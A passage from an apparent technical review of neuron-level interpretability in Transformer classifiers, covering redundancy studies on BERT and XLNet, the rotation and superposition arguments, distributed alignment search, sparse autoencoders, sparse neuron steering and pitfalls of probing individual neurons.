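The totals are the same for both models, but BERT's top neurons come from all layers and often serve several labels each. XLNet's come from fewer layers, and each label has fewer neurons, most of which it doesn't share with other labels. Durrani and colleagues call BERT the most distributed of the four models they tested, so it may be unusually hard to explain by naming a few neurons.

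Within each task, some labels need far fewer neurons than others. Interjections and the particle "to" needed few neurons in all four models, while plural proper nouns and the beginnings of verb phrases needed many. In the 2023 study by Durrani and colleagues, numbers and determiners such as "the" needed as few as ten neurons. In the LSTM translation models, a couple of neurons accounted for the names of the months. Durrani and colleagues attribute the pattern to how varied the words' contexts are. Determiners are a short, closed list of words that behave much the same way everywhere, while nouns are an open-ended class that occurs in all sorts of sentences.

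The spread also appears outside English. In *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models*, Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to nine pre-trained Arabic models and found the highest-ranked neurons well spread across the network, with a substantial share in the embedding and last layers.

All of these are linguistic properties that researchers read from models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned classifiers, however, need few neurons even for sentiment. If labels with many possible wordings always needed many neurons, sentiment should need more than determiners do, because people can express approval in many ways.

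### How much of a fine-tuned classifier is redundant?

In the 2020 study, Dalvi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on seven sentence-level tasks, including SST-2, QNLI and MNLI, and recorded the classification token's vector at every layer. They also used four word-level tasks, for which they did not fine-tune the pre-trained models. They distinguished general redundancy, which is similarity between neurons regardless of the task, from task-specific redundancy, which is whatever is unnecessary for a particular task.

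To measure general redundancy, they computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons $x$ and $y$ and turned it into a distance:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - |\text{corr}(x, y)|$$

They clustered neurons that were close together, without using the task labels, then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained a probe on those alone. With a distance threshold of 0.7, BERT kept on average 1,488 of its 9,984 neurons, and average accuracy over the eleven tasks was 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for the full set. They based their statement that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant on this result. For the seven fine-tuned tasks alone, the share works out at about 81%, with accuracy falling by roughly half a point.

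They report a higher figure, 92%, for XLNet and conclude that it is more redundant than BERT. But the 92% averages only the four word-level tasks. Over all eleven tasks, XLNet keeps about 1,515 neurons, so its redundant share is also 85%.

About half of BERT's neurons closely resemble another neuron. At a distance threshold of 0.3, where neurons in a cluster have a correlation of about 0.7 or more, BERT kept 4,935 neurons, or half. The 85% figure for redundant neurons relies on a threshold of 0.7. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, at which two neurons share only 9% of their variance. So a further third of the neurons can be removed because the remaining ones together still provide enough information, not because they are copies of others.

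The architecture should also produce some of this resemblance. At the stricter threshold, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same or neighbouring layers. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so a hidden dimension in layer 6 still contains most of what it did in layer 5. Counting each dimension separately in all 13 layers makes the network look more redundant than any single layer is.

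To measure task-specific redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons with linguistic correlation analysis and searched for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97% of the full probe's accuracy. The table shows their results for fine-tuned BERT.

| Task | Accuracy, all 9,984 neurons | Neurons in the smallest group | Accuracy, smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 91.2% | 10 | 90.8% |
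| SST-2 | 90.6% | 30 | 88.4% |
| MNLI | 81.7% | 30 | 81.8% |
| QNLI | 90.3% | 40 | 89.1% |
| MRPC | 86.3% | 190 | 85.0% |
| RTE | 69.7% | 320 | 68.6% |

The word-level tasks needed between 290 and 750 neurons in BERT. The phrase task needed the most, and the paper's headline claim that a task can do without at least 92% of the neurons is based on it. The fine-tuned tasks can do without 96% or more. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning combines many word-level features into a few sentence-level features. They describe the reduction as lossless, but performance on SST-2 falls by 2.2 points.

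On its own, this table supports the few-neurons view just as well as the redundancy view. Thirty neurons are enough to predict sentiment, and the other 9,954 may contain the same information or none at all. Dalvi and colleagues count irrelevant neurons as redundant because they want to make models smaller. The difference matters for explanations, since if the other neurons were irrelevant, the thirty would be a good answer to where the classifier represents sentiment.

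Their layer-by-layer results help distinguish the two possibilities. On SST-2, a probe on the classification token's vector from any one of layers 8 to 12 scored between 90.1% and 90.6%, as good as a probe on all the layers together. Five separate sets of 768 neurons can therefore each predict the label. On QNLI and MNLI, only the last two layers individually matched the result from all the layers, and on RTE no single layer did.

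However, the classification head takes its input only from layer 12, so the five layers are not independent backups. If a researcher removed the sentiment information at layer 12, the intact copies in layers 8 to 11 could no longer affect the label. Explaining the classifier's decision therefore requires knowing how redundant the information is within a layer, especially the last one.

The smallest groups in the table are also larger than necessary. The best single dimension in Rudman and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT did better on SST-2 than the thirty neurons here, although they had fine-tuned their own models. For QNLI, Dalvi and colleagues themselves needed only 10 neurons when they clustered them before ranking, compared with 40 in BERT and 20 in XLNet from ranking alone. Since $\lambda_2$ shares weight among correlated neurons, near-duplicates can fill the top of a ranking. It is also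 disputed whether a large weight indicates importance at all. Thirty is therefore an upper limit on how many neurons are needed to predict the label.

### Random neurons from a single layer

Experiments on image models test redundancy within one layer more directly. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained linear probes on randomly chosen neurons from the next-to-last layer of frozen vision models. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, that layer has 2,048 neurons. A probe on a random 20% of them, about 410, came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer when sorting the small photographs in CIFAR10 into ten classes.

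They call this diffused redundancy: almost any random group above a certain size does nearly as well as the whole layer. Their measure is the largest share of the neurons that one can discard while keeping a fraction $\delta$ of the performance:

$$DR(g, T, \delta) = 1 - \frac{1}{|g|}\,\min\left\{ f \;:\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_f|} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_f} \frac{T(m \odot g)}{T(g)} \ge \delta \right\}$$

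Here $g$ is the layer, $|g|$ is its number of neurons, and $T$ is the accuracy of a probe on the task. $\mathcal{M}_f$ is the set of all selections of $f$ neurons, and $m \odot g$ is the layer restricted to the selection $m$. A value of 0.7 means that a random 30% of the neurons is enough on average. There are too many selections to try them all, so Nanda and colleagues tested a few sizes and drew five random selections for each, which makes the values coarse.

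Two of the models were vision Transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches, much as BERT processes text as a sequence of tokens. The layer has 384 neurons in both ViTs, and $\delta$ is 0.9.

| Model | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ViT S-32 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

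On CIFAR10, about 115 of the 384 neurons, chosen at random, are enough to keep 90% of the accuracy. This standard is lenient, because a probe with a full accuracy of 90% could fall to 81% and still meet it. The two tasks with around 100 classes needed more neurons than the other two, which suggests that a task with two labels, such as SST-2, would need even fewer.

To find out why random groups work, Nanda and colleagues compared them with principal components. Each component is a weighted mixture of all the layer's neurons, and the first $k$ components are the $k$ directions that capture the most variance. In ResNet50, a probe on $k$ random neurons did worse than a probe on the first $k$ components when $k$ was below about 20% of the layer's neurons. Above that, the two were nearly equal. A random fifth of the neurons therefore captures roughly as much of the layer's variation as any equal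 number of directions could.

When Nanda and colleagues compressed the layer to $k$ numbers, each a randomly weighted mixture of all its neurons, the probe did clearly worse than on $k$ randomly chosen neurons. So although many of this network's neurons are interchangeable with one another, they are not interchangeable with arbitrary directions.

This redundancy depends on the layer having more neurons than the task needs. Nanda and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, and a version with only eight neurons needed more than 90% of them. Varying the strength of dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, made almost no difference. BERT-base has 768 dimensions to represent what is often a choice between two labels, so its last layer probably has a lot of redundancy.

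As Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, a few classes lost much more accuracy than the others. A group of neurons can therefore come close to the whole layer's average accuracy and still perform poorly on some classes.

All of this concerns frozen vision models. Durrani and colleagues tested random groups of neurons in BERT, which is a close parallel for text, but they drew the groups from 13 layers at once, used a model without fine-tuning, and trained the probes to predict linguistic properties. A direct test for an encoder classifier would be to fine-tune it, draw random groups from the 768 dimensions of the last layer's classification-token vector, and retrain the head on each group.

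### Why a small predictive set doesn't prove localisation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a small set of neurons can predict a label that the whole layer encodes. Suppose each of a layer's 768 neurons averages 0.3 on positive texts and −0.3 on negative ones. Each neuron also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in any two neurons has a correlation of 0.05. A classifier averages $k$ of the neurons and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero.

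Averaging leaves the signal at 0.3 but reduces the variance of the noise to

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k} \times 0.05 = 0.05 + \frac{0.95}{k}$$

The accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.05 + 0.95/k}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Neurons averaged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 768 | 91% |

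The first neurons add a lot of accuracy because their independent noise cancels out. The noise they share doesn't cancel, so accuracy levels off and the last 668 neurons add less than two points. The layer contains seven separate groups of 100 neurons that would each almost match the whole layer, and 38 separate groups of 20 that would each reach 83%. A researcher who kept only one group of 100 could report that 13% of the layer almost matches the whole, although the other six groups would do equally well.

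Replacing any 20 neurons with their average value, which is zero here, lowers accuracy by less than 0.01 points, and replacing half the layer lowers it by about 0.3 points. All the neurons are equally informative by construction, so any "top 20" list would reflect chance variation in the training sample. The skew that Dalvi and colleagues found shows that real neurons differ in strength, so a ranking of them can be partly right.

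A single neuron in this layer predicts the task weakly, unlike the best ones in RoBERTa and BERT, but different numbers can produce strong single neurons too. If each neuron has a signal of 1.3 and the noise correlation is 0.9, one neuron alone reaches 90.3% accuracy and all 768 reach 91.5%. The neurons are nearly copies of each other, so removing the best one changes almost nothing. If instead only one neuron has a signal of 1.3 and the other 767 contain only noise, that neuron still reaches 90.3% alone, but removing it leaves the classifier guessing at 50%. A probe restricted to the best neuron would give the same result in both layers.

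## The case that the neuron is the wrong unit of explanation

In the example of 768 weakly informative neurons, the classifier uses only their average, and removing any 20 of them made almost no difference. The information looks redundant if one counts neurons, but all of it lies along a single direction, meaning a fixed weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer. On the wrong-unit view, real encoders are often like this, and experiments on single neurons depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

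### The argument from rotation

The direction in the example is the vector

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{768}}\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

It has a length of 1 and a value of about 0.036 in each coordinate. Now take a rotation matrix $\mathbf{R}$ whose first row is $\mathbf{u}$ and replace the layer's vector $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{h}$. The next linear map, with weights $\mathbf{W}$, can undo the change if its weights become $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{R}^\top$:

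$$(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{R}^\top)(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

The rotated network gives the same output as the original for every text. But its first coordinate averages $0.3 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 8.3$ on positive texts and −8.3 on negative ones. The noise in that coordinate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 767 \times 0.05} \approx 6.3$, so the coordinate alone predicts the label with 91% accuracy, while the other 767 contain only noise.

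| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single coordinate | 62% | 91% |
| Classifier's accuracy with that coordinate set to its average | 91% | 50% |

A researcher would call the task information redundant in the original network and localised in the rotated one, although both compute the same function. Task information described as distributed over neurons may therefore be localised in a direction that doesn't line up with any neuron.

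This can be trivially true, though. With a linear head and two labels, the margin between the scores depends on the CLS vector only through its component along $\mathbf{w}_{\text{pos}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{neg}}$, so every such classifier localises its final decision in one direction, whatever it has learned. The wrong-unit view is substantial only when applied to earlier layers, or to directions that represent recognisable parts of the task, such as whether a sentence contains a negation.

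### Neurons that are more than arbitrary axes

The main reply is that some sets of axes are special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the network makes features more likely to line up with them. A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents.

The clearest cause of a privileged basis is the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and the function sets negative values to zero. The output is (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the inputs become (0, −1.41) and the output is (0, 0), which no rotation can turn back into (1, 0). The next layer can't undo the change of axes here, so the rotation argument fails for feed-forward neurons. However, a privileged basis only encourages features to line up with neurons,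 and Elhage and colleagues stress that they often don't.

Hidden dimensions have no activation function applied to each one separately. However, layer normalisation, the rescaling step between blocks, gives each dimension its own learned scale. The optimiser may matter too. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. On the first step, this makes every change the same size, so a gradient of (0.8, 0.6) produces a step along (1, 1). If one axis had pointed along the gradient, the step would have kept the gradient's direction.

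*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured the effect in a matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the axes changed the matrix Adam found by about a third of its size, while gradient descent gave the same result to within rounding error. The rotation did not systematically change how well Adam recovered the target, so the standard axes had no advantage.

Outlier dimensions are the main evidence that hidden dimensions are not arbitrary in practice. If each feature of a language model pointed in a random direction, it would put only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each of the $d$ coordinates, and extreme values in a few coordinates would be very unlikely. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a language model with 200 million parameters. They counted dimensions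 with an activation above 6 in absolute value, whereas Rudman and colleagues used a variance rule. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher if a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Replacing layer normalisation with a version that has a single scale for all coordinates did not remove the outliers, so Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused them but could not prove it. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, then trained GPT-2 models, which are decoders, with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also rescales each weight's gradient) and about 3 with plain gradient descent. The model trained with plain gradient descent also learned more slowly and performed worse in the end, which weakens the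 comparison. But a modified Adam that works in rotated coordinates removed the outliers without hurting performance.

Kaul and colleagues therefore suggest that the outlier dimensions are a by-product of the optimiser and don't represent anything meaningful in the text. This may not hold for fine-tuned encoders, where Rudman and colleagues found several outlier dimensions that each predict the label. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with Adam, but these experiments on the causes of outliers did not include encoders.

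A single dimension of fine-tuned BERT can be very accurate even if the task does not line up with the axes. When the dimensions share most of their noise, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the best one reaches about 91% accuracy whichever way the axes point. One could test for this by rotating the CLS vectors at random and searching for the best dimension again. If the new best dimension did just as well, the original axes would not be special for that task.

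### More features than neurons

If a layer has at least as many neurons as features, a change of axes can in principle give each feature its own coordinate. In superposition, the layer stores more features than it has neurons, so no change of axes can do this.

Suppose two neurons have to store three features. The network can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

$$\mathbf{f}_1 = (1,\, 0), \quad \mathbf{f}_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \quad \mathbf{f}_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

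The two activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding component of that feature's direction, adds the results and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Values read for features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
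| 3 only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. With two, each appears at half strength, and with all three the activations cancel out. If each feature independently occurs in 5% of texts, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of texts, whereas giving each neuron its own feature would lose the third feature completely. If each feature occurs in half of all texts, two or more coincide half the time, and superposition is no longer worthwhile.

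Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks. Layers with hundreds of dimensions have room for far more features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

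Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers often infer superposition from polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two neurons store two features along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, and a 45-degree rotation separates the features completely. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the opposite case, superposition in which only one neuron represents each feature. Each of 100 neurons responds to one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it responds to one coherent property that the researcher doesn't recognise. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

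Plain redundancy is different again, because it uses more neurons than a feature needs. Removing a neuron has a different effect in each case:

| Arrangement | Features | Neurons | After removing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | 1 | 2 | the feature is intact |
| Mixed along the diagonals, as above | 2 | 2 | without neuron 1, the features cancel out if both are present; without neuron 2, they are indistinguishable |
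| Superposition, as above | 3 | 2 | without neuron 1, feature 1 is lost; without neuron 2, features 2 and 3 are indistinguishable |

A layer can have both redundancy and superposition. Fine-tuning might spread a sentiment label redundantly over the last layer while hundreds of rarer features, such as topics or names, share the same neurons. Removing a neuron would then damage those features but leave the label intact. Superposition of the task labels seems unlikely in the last layer, because it has far more dimensions than there are labels. Superposition is more plausible in middle layers, where the encoder must represent many properties of words and phrases.

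### Learning a direction and swapping it

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 as a form of activation patching that doesn't depend on the neuron axes. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate step, for example that a classifier works out whether a sentence is negated before it decides on a label. The method then looks for the directions that carry the step:

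1. Choose a layer and a small number $k$ of perpendicular directions $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_k$, at first at random.
2. Run the network on a base text and on a source text, and record the layer's vectors $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$.
3. Replace the base vector's component along each direction with the source vector's, leaving the rest alone, and let the network finish:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(\mathbf{r}_i \cdot (\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)\bigr)\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

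4. Compare the output with the label that the hypothesis predicts for a base text with the source text's value of the intermediate step. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to reduce the difference, keeping the network's own weights frozen, and repeat with new pairs of texts.

If every $\mathbf{r}_i$ is an axis, this is ordinary patching of $k$ neurons. In the rotation example, the search could find $\mathbf{u}$, and patching along it would transfer the whole label signal, which patching any single neuron would barely change. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks including a BERT classifier for sentence pairs with and without negation, and reported that it found structure earlier methods had missed.

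The freedom to choose any direction also creates a risk, which Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described later in 2023. A swap can change the output through a route that the network never uses on real text. Take a layer with three coordinates, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where the classifier outputs "positive" if $b + c$ is above zero:

- $a$ is 1 on positive texts and −1 on negative ones, but the classifier ignores it.
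- $b$ affects the output, but it is 0 on every real text.
- $c$ is 0.5 on positive texts and −0.5 on negative ones.

Only $c$ determines the label. Swapping the component along the direction halfway between $a$ and $b$ from a positive text into a negative one changes the vector from (−1, 0, −0.5) to (0, 1, −0.5). This raises $b + c$ from −0.5 to 0.5 and flips the label, because the swap transfers label information from $a$ to $b$. Swapping $a$ alone or $b$ alone would not change the label.

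Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and demonstrated it in GPT-2 models. They recommended checking whether the effect remains when one swaps only the part of the direction that can affect the next layer. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the check can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

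The reply weakens the proposed check more than it weakens the example. In the example, a successful swap still identifies the wrong route, whatever one calls it. Patching single neurons can also mislead, since a hidden dimension is itself a direction and could mix an ignored signal with an unused one. But a researcher who tests 768 axes has far fewer chances to find such a mixture than an optimiser that searches all directions for whatever changes the output.

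### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a hypothesis about what they represent. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common form, in which $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's vector, $\mathbf{z}$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction:

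$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the features' total activation, so most features are zero on any given input. An autoencoder with three features and the directions from the superposition example could be used to identify which feature is present from two neurons, provided that only one is. But success would not prove superposition, because these methods can find interpretable features without it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

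Most sparse autoencoders have been trained on decoder models. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a BERT-base classifier fine-tuned on AG News. It turns the 768 hidden dimensions at each token into 6,144 features, exactly eight of which are active at a time. Some features are easy to name, such as those for sports statistics, hostages and two Nintendo consoles. For each feature, Kerrigan and colleagues collected the articles that activate it and counted how many the classifier labelled correctly and incorrectly. These counts show, for instance, which features are active on science articles that the classifier mistakes for business.

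Some of their features are no cleaner than neurons. One responds most strongly to the space shuttle but also, more weakly, to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. Some of the five doctoral students who tried the tool doubted the quality of the features, partly because they could not reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own test sentences. Kerrigan and colleagues also point out that their rankings show only correlation. They did not change any feature to see whether the label changed, so the sports-statistics feature may accompany the "sports" label without causing it. No one appears to have run such causal tests yet on features in fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa or ModernBERT classifiers.

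In the most systematic evaluation, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. For each class in a dataset, they listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation, then counted how many were on every list. They did the same with the features of sparse autoencoders. For four parts of speech, an autoencoder with some 16,000 features roughly halved the overlap, from about 38% of the top 80 neurons to about 18% of the top 80 features.

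The 38% is probably an overestimate of how polysemantic the hidden dimensions are. A dimension that has a high value on every text is listed for all four classes, even though it responds to none of them in particular. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how far apart a neuron's activations are for different classes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully separate). On AG News, the average score across a layer of Gemma rose from 0.366 for hidden dimensions to 0.650 with 16,000 features and 0.709 with 65,000. This measure is also biased, because a feature scores 1 whenever all its activations belong to a single class, even if it fires on only one article.

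More features did not always help. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Fereidouni and colleagues also tested SST-2, where 16,000 features raised the score from 0.183 to 0.386 but 65,000 raised it only to 0.219.

They also tried to make the models lose one class while keeping the others. Setting the most active autoencoder features to zero worked better than doing the same to hidden dimensions in only 19 of 40 comparisons, no more than chance would produce, so cleaner features are not automatically better targets for ablation. Features did clearly better with two methods that weaken activations instead of removing them. Weakening an activation according to how typical it is of the target class worked better on features in 38 comparisons, and weakening a neuron's output according to how well that neuron detects the class worked better on features in all 40.

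Comparing autoencoder features with hidden dimensions may also understate how useful neurons are as units of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier studies compared autoencoders with the wrong kind of neuron. Arora and Wu's team looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder, choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" with all other units of that kind set to their average values. Sets of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the feed-forward block's output. With a better method of ranking units, about 200 feed-forward neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Autoencoder features did no better than feed-forward neurons.

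This fits the rotation argument, which applies to the block's output coordinates but not to its feed-forward neurons. If encoders behave similarly, the claim that the neuron is the wrong unit is a stronger objection to explanations based on hidden dimensions than to those based on feed-forward neurons. However, the task was a narrow grammatical choice, and 200 neurons is still a large number.

### Steering a model through a handful of neurons

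The rotation argument suggests changing a model's behaviour by pushing all neurons along one direction. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, changed a few individual neurons instead. They worked with three decoders (Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) and twelve tasks, such as translating a word into French, naming a country's capital or labelling the sentiment of a short text. They used a third kind of neuron, a single output coordinate of an attention head. Qwen 3 has 147,456 of these neurons.

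The method first runs the model on prompts with ten solved examples and on prompts with none, and records how each neuron's average activation differs. It then uses gradients to estimate which differences would most increase the probability of the right answer, and repeatedly revises which neurons to change and by how much. Changing 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of the total, raised average accuracy on prompts without examples from 1–28% to 86–98%, depending on the model and type of task. For some tasks, 4 to 32 neurons were enough. In a July 2026 summary, Ernst and colleagues put the smallest effective share at 0.01%, which would be about 15 neurons in Qwen 3.

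The repeated revision matters because neurons interact. Suppose a network makes two copies of its input and multiplies them. If the input is 1, raising it by 1 increases the output by 3, from 1 to 4, and raising only one of the copies by 1 increases the output by 1, from 1 to 2. Doing both gives 3 × 2 = 6, an increase of 5, although the separate effects add up to only 4. A fixed direction added at one layer cannot adjust for such effects between layers. When Ernst and colleagues chose 64 neurons by their separate estimated effects and scaled them all equally, accuracy reached only 53% to 74%.

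Dense directions did worse still, scoring 33% to 63% even at the best layer for each task. But those directions are averages of activations, whereas Ernst and colleagues optimised their neurons for the right answers. In a second test, inserting a given concept into free text, dense methods that also use optimisation did about as well as the sparse one. Once the budget reached 64 neurons, a single layer was enough for the twelve tasks, so spreading changes across layers helps mainly with very small sets of neurons.

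The results show that a small set of coordinates can be enough to change behaviour, but not that these coordinates are natural units. An attention head applies no nonlinear function to its output coordinates, so one could rotate them within each head and adjust the weights on either side without changing the model's output. A small set of rotated coordinates might work equally well.

The intervention also doesn't explain how an encoder classifier chooses between labels. In the sentiment task, Ernst and colleagues add the same values to the same 64 neurons whether the text is positive or negative. This can get the model to label sentiment, but the rest of the network still has to determine which label is right for a particular text.

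## Whether the classifier uses what can be read from a neuron

BERT's last layer contains information that a classifier cannot use. A probe might read the sentiment perfectly from that layer's vectors at "slow" and "good", but the classifier discards them. Vectors can also influence a model's answer when a probe can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision Transformers trained to count objects. In their middle layers, the vectors at the positions showing the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count at the same positions, but changing the vectors there had little effect on the answer.

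Even after training on a task, a classifier may not use everything that can be read from its neurons. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also encoded linguistic properties that the task didn't need. Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors the models started with.

### Three rankings of the same neurons

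*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) provides the most detailed test of individual neurons. It studies multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Both models were pre-trained but not fine-tuned as classifiers, so their output in these experiments is a predicted word.

Their neurons are the 768 hidden dimensions of layers 2, 7 and 12. They looked for 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 configurations of one language, one attribute and one layer. For each configuration they ranked the neurons in three ways:

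- Linear: train a linear probe and sort the neurons by the average absolute size of their weights (a variant of linguistic correlation analysis).
- Gaussian: model the activations as normally distributed, then repeatedly add whichever neuron most improves the resulting classifier.
- Probeless: sort the neurons by how much their average activation differs between labels, without training anything.

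If $q_i(z)$ is neuron $i$'s average activation on words with label $z$, its probeless score is

$$r_i = \sum_{z, z'} |q_i(z) - q_i(z')|$$

The three rankings agree to some extent. Three random selections of 100 neurons out of 768 would share 1.69 on average, and the top 100 of the three rankings shared more than that in every configuration, though even slight agreement would exceed this baseline. The probeless ranking was also consistent across languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, whereas two random selections would share about 13. The Gaussian ranking was rarely as consistent.

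### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons, often the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov instead paired every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They also reversed each of the three rankings, so that the supposedly least informative neurons came first, and added a random ranking.

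In almost half of the configurations, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some, once it had enough neurons, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe with its own best neurons. In others, the Gaussian probe failed because the activations weren't normally distributed, and even the linear probe with random or reversed rankings beat it. High accuracy on a short list of neurons is therefore weak evidence that the list is good.

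The rankings still have some value, since with the probe held fixed, the proper order usually did better than a random one. For small groups of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with a control task, a method from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

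Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe and a small neural network did about equally well on the real task, but the network was much better at memorising:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on random labels isn't solely due to the probe, because the model's own vectors may make the words easier to identify. The random-label test also doesn't carry over directly to whole texts, because a probe can reuse a memorised label when a word recurs, but a film review usually appears only once. For a text classifier, the random-weight network that Wang and colleagues used is a more informative baseline.

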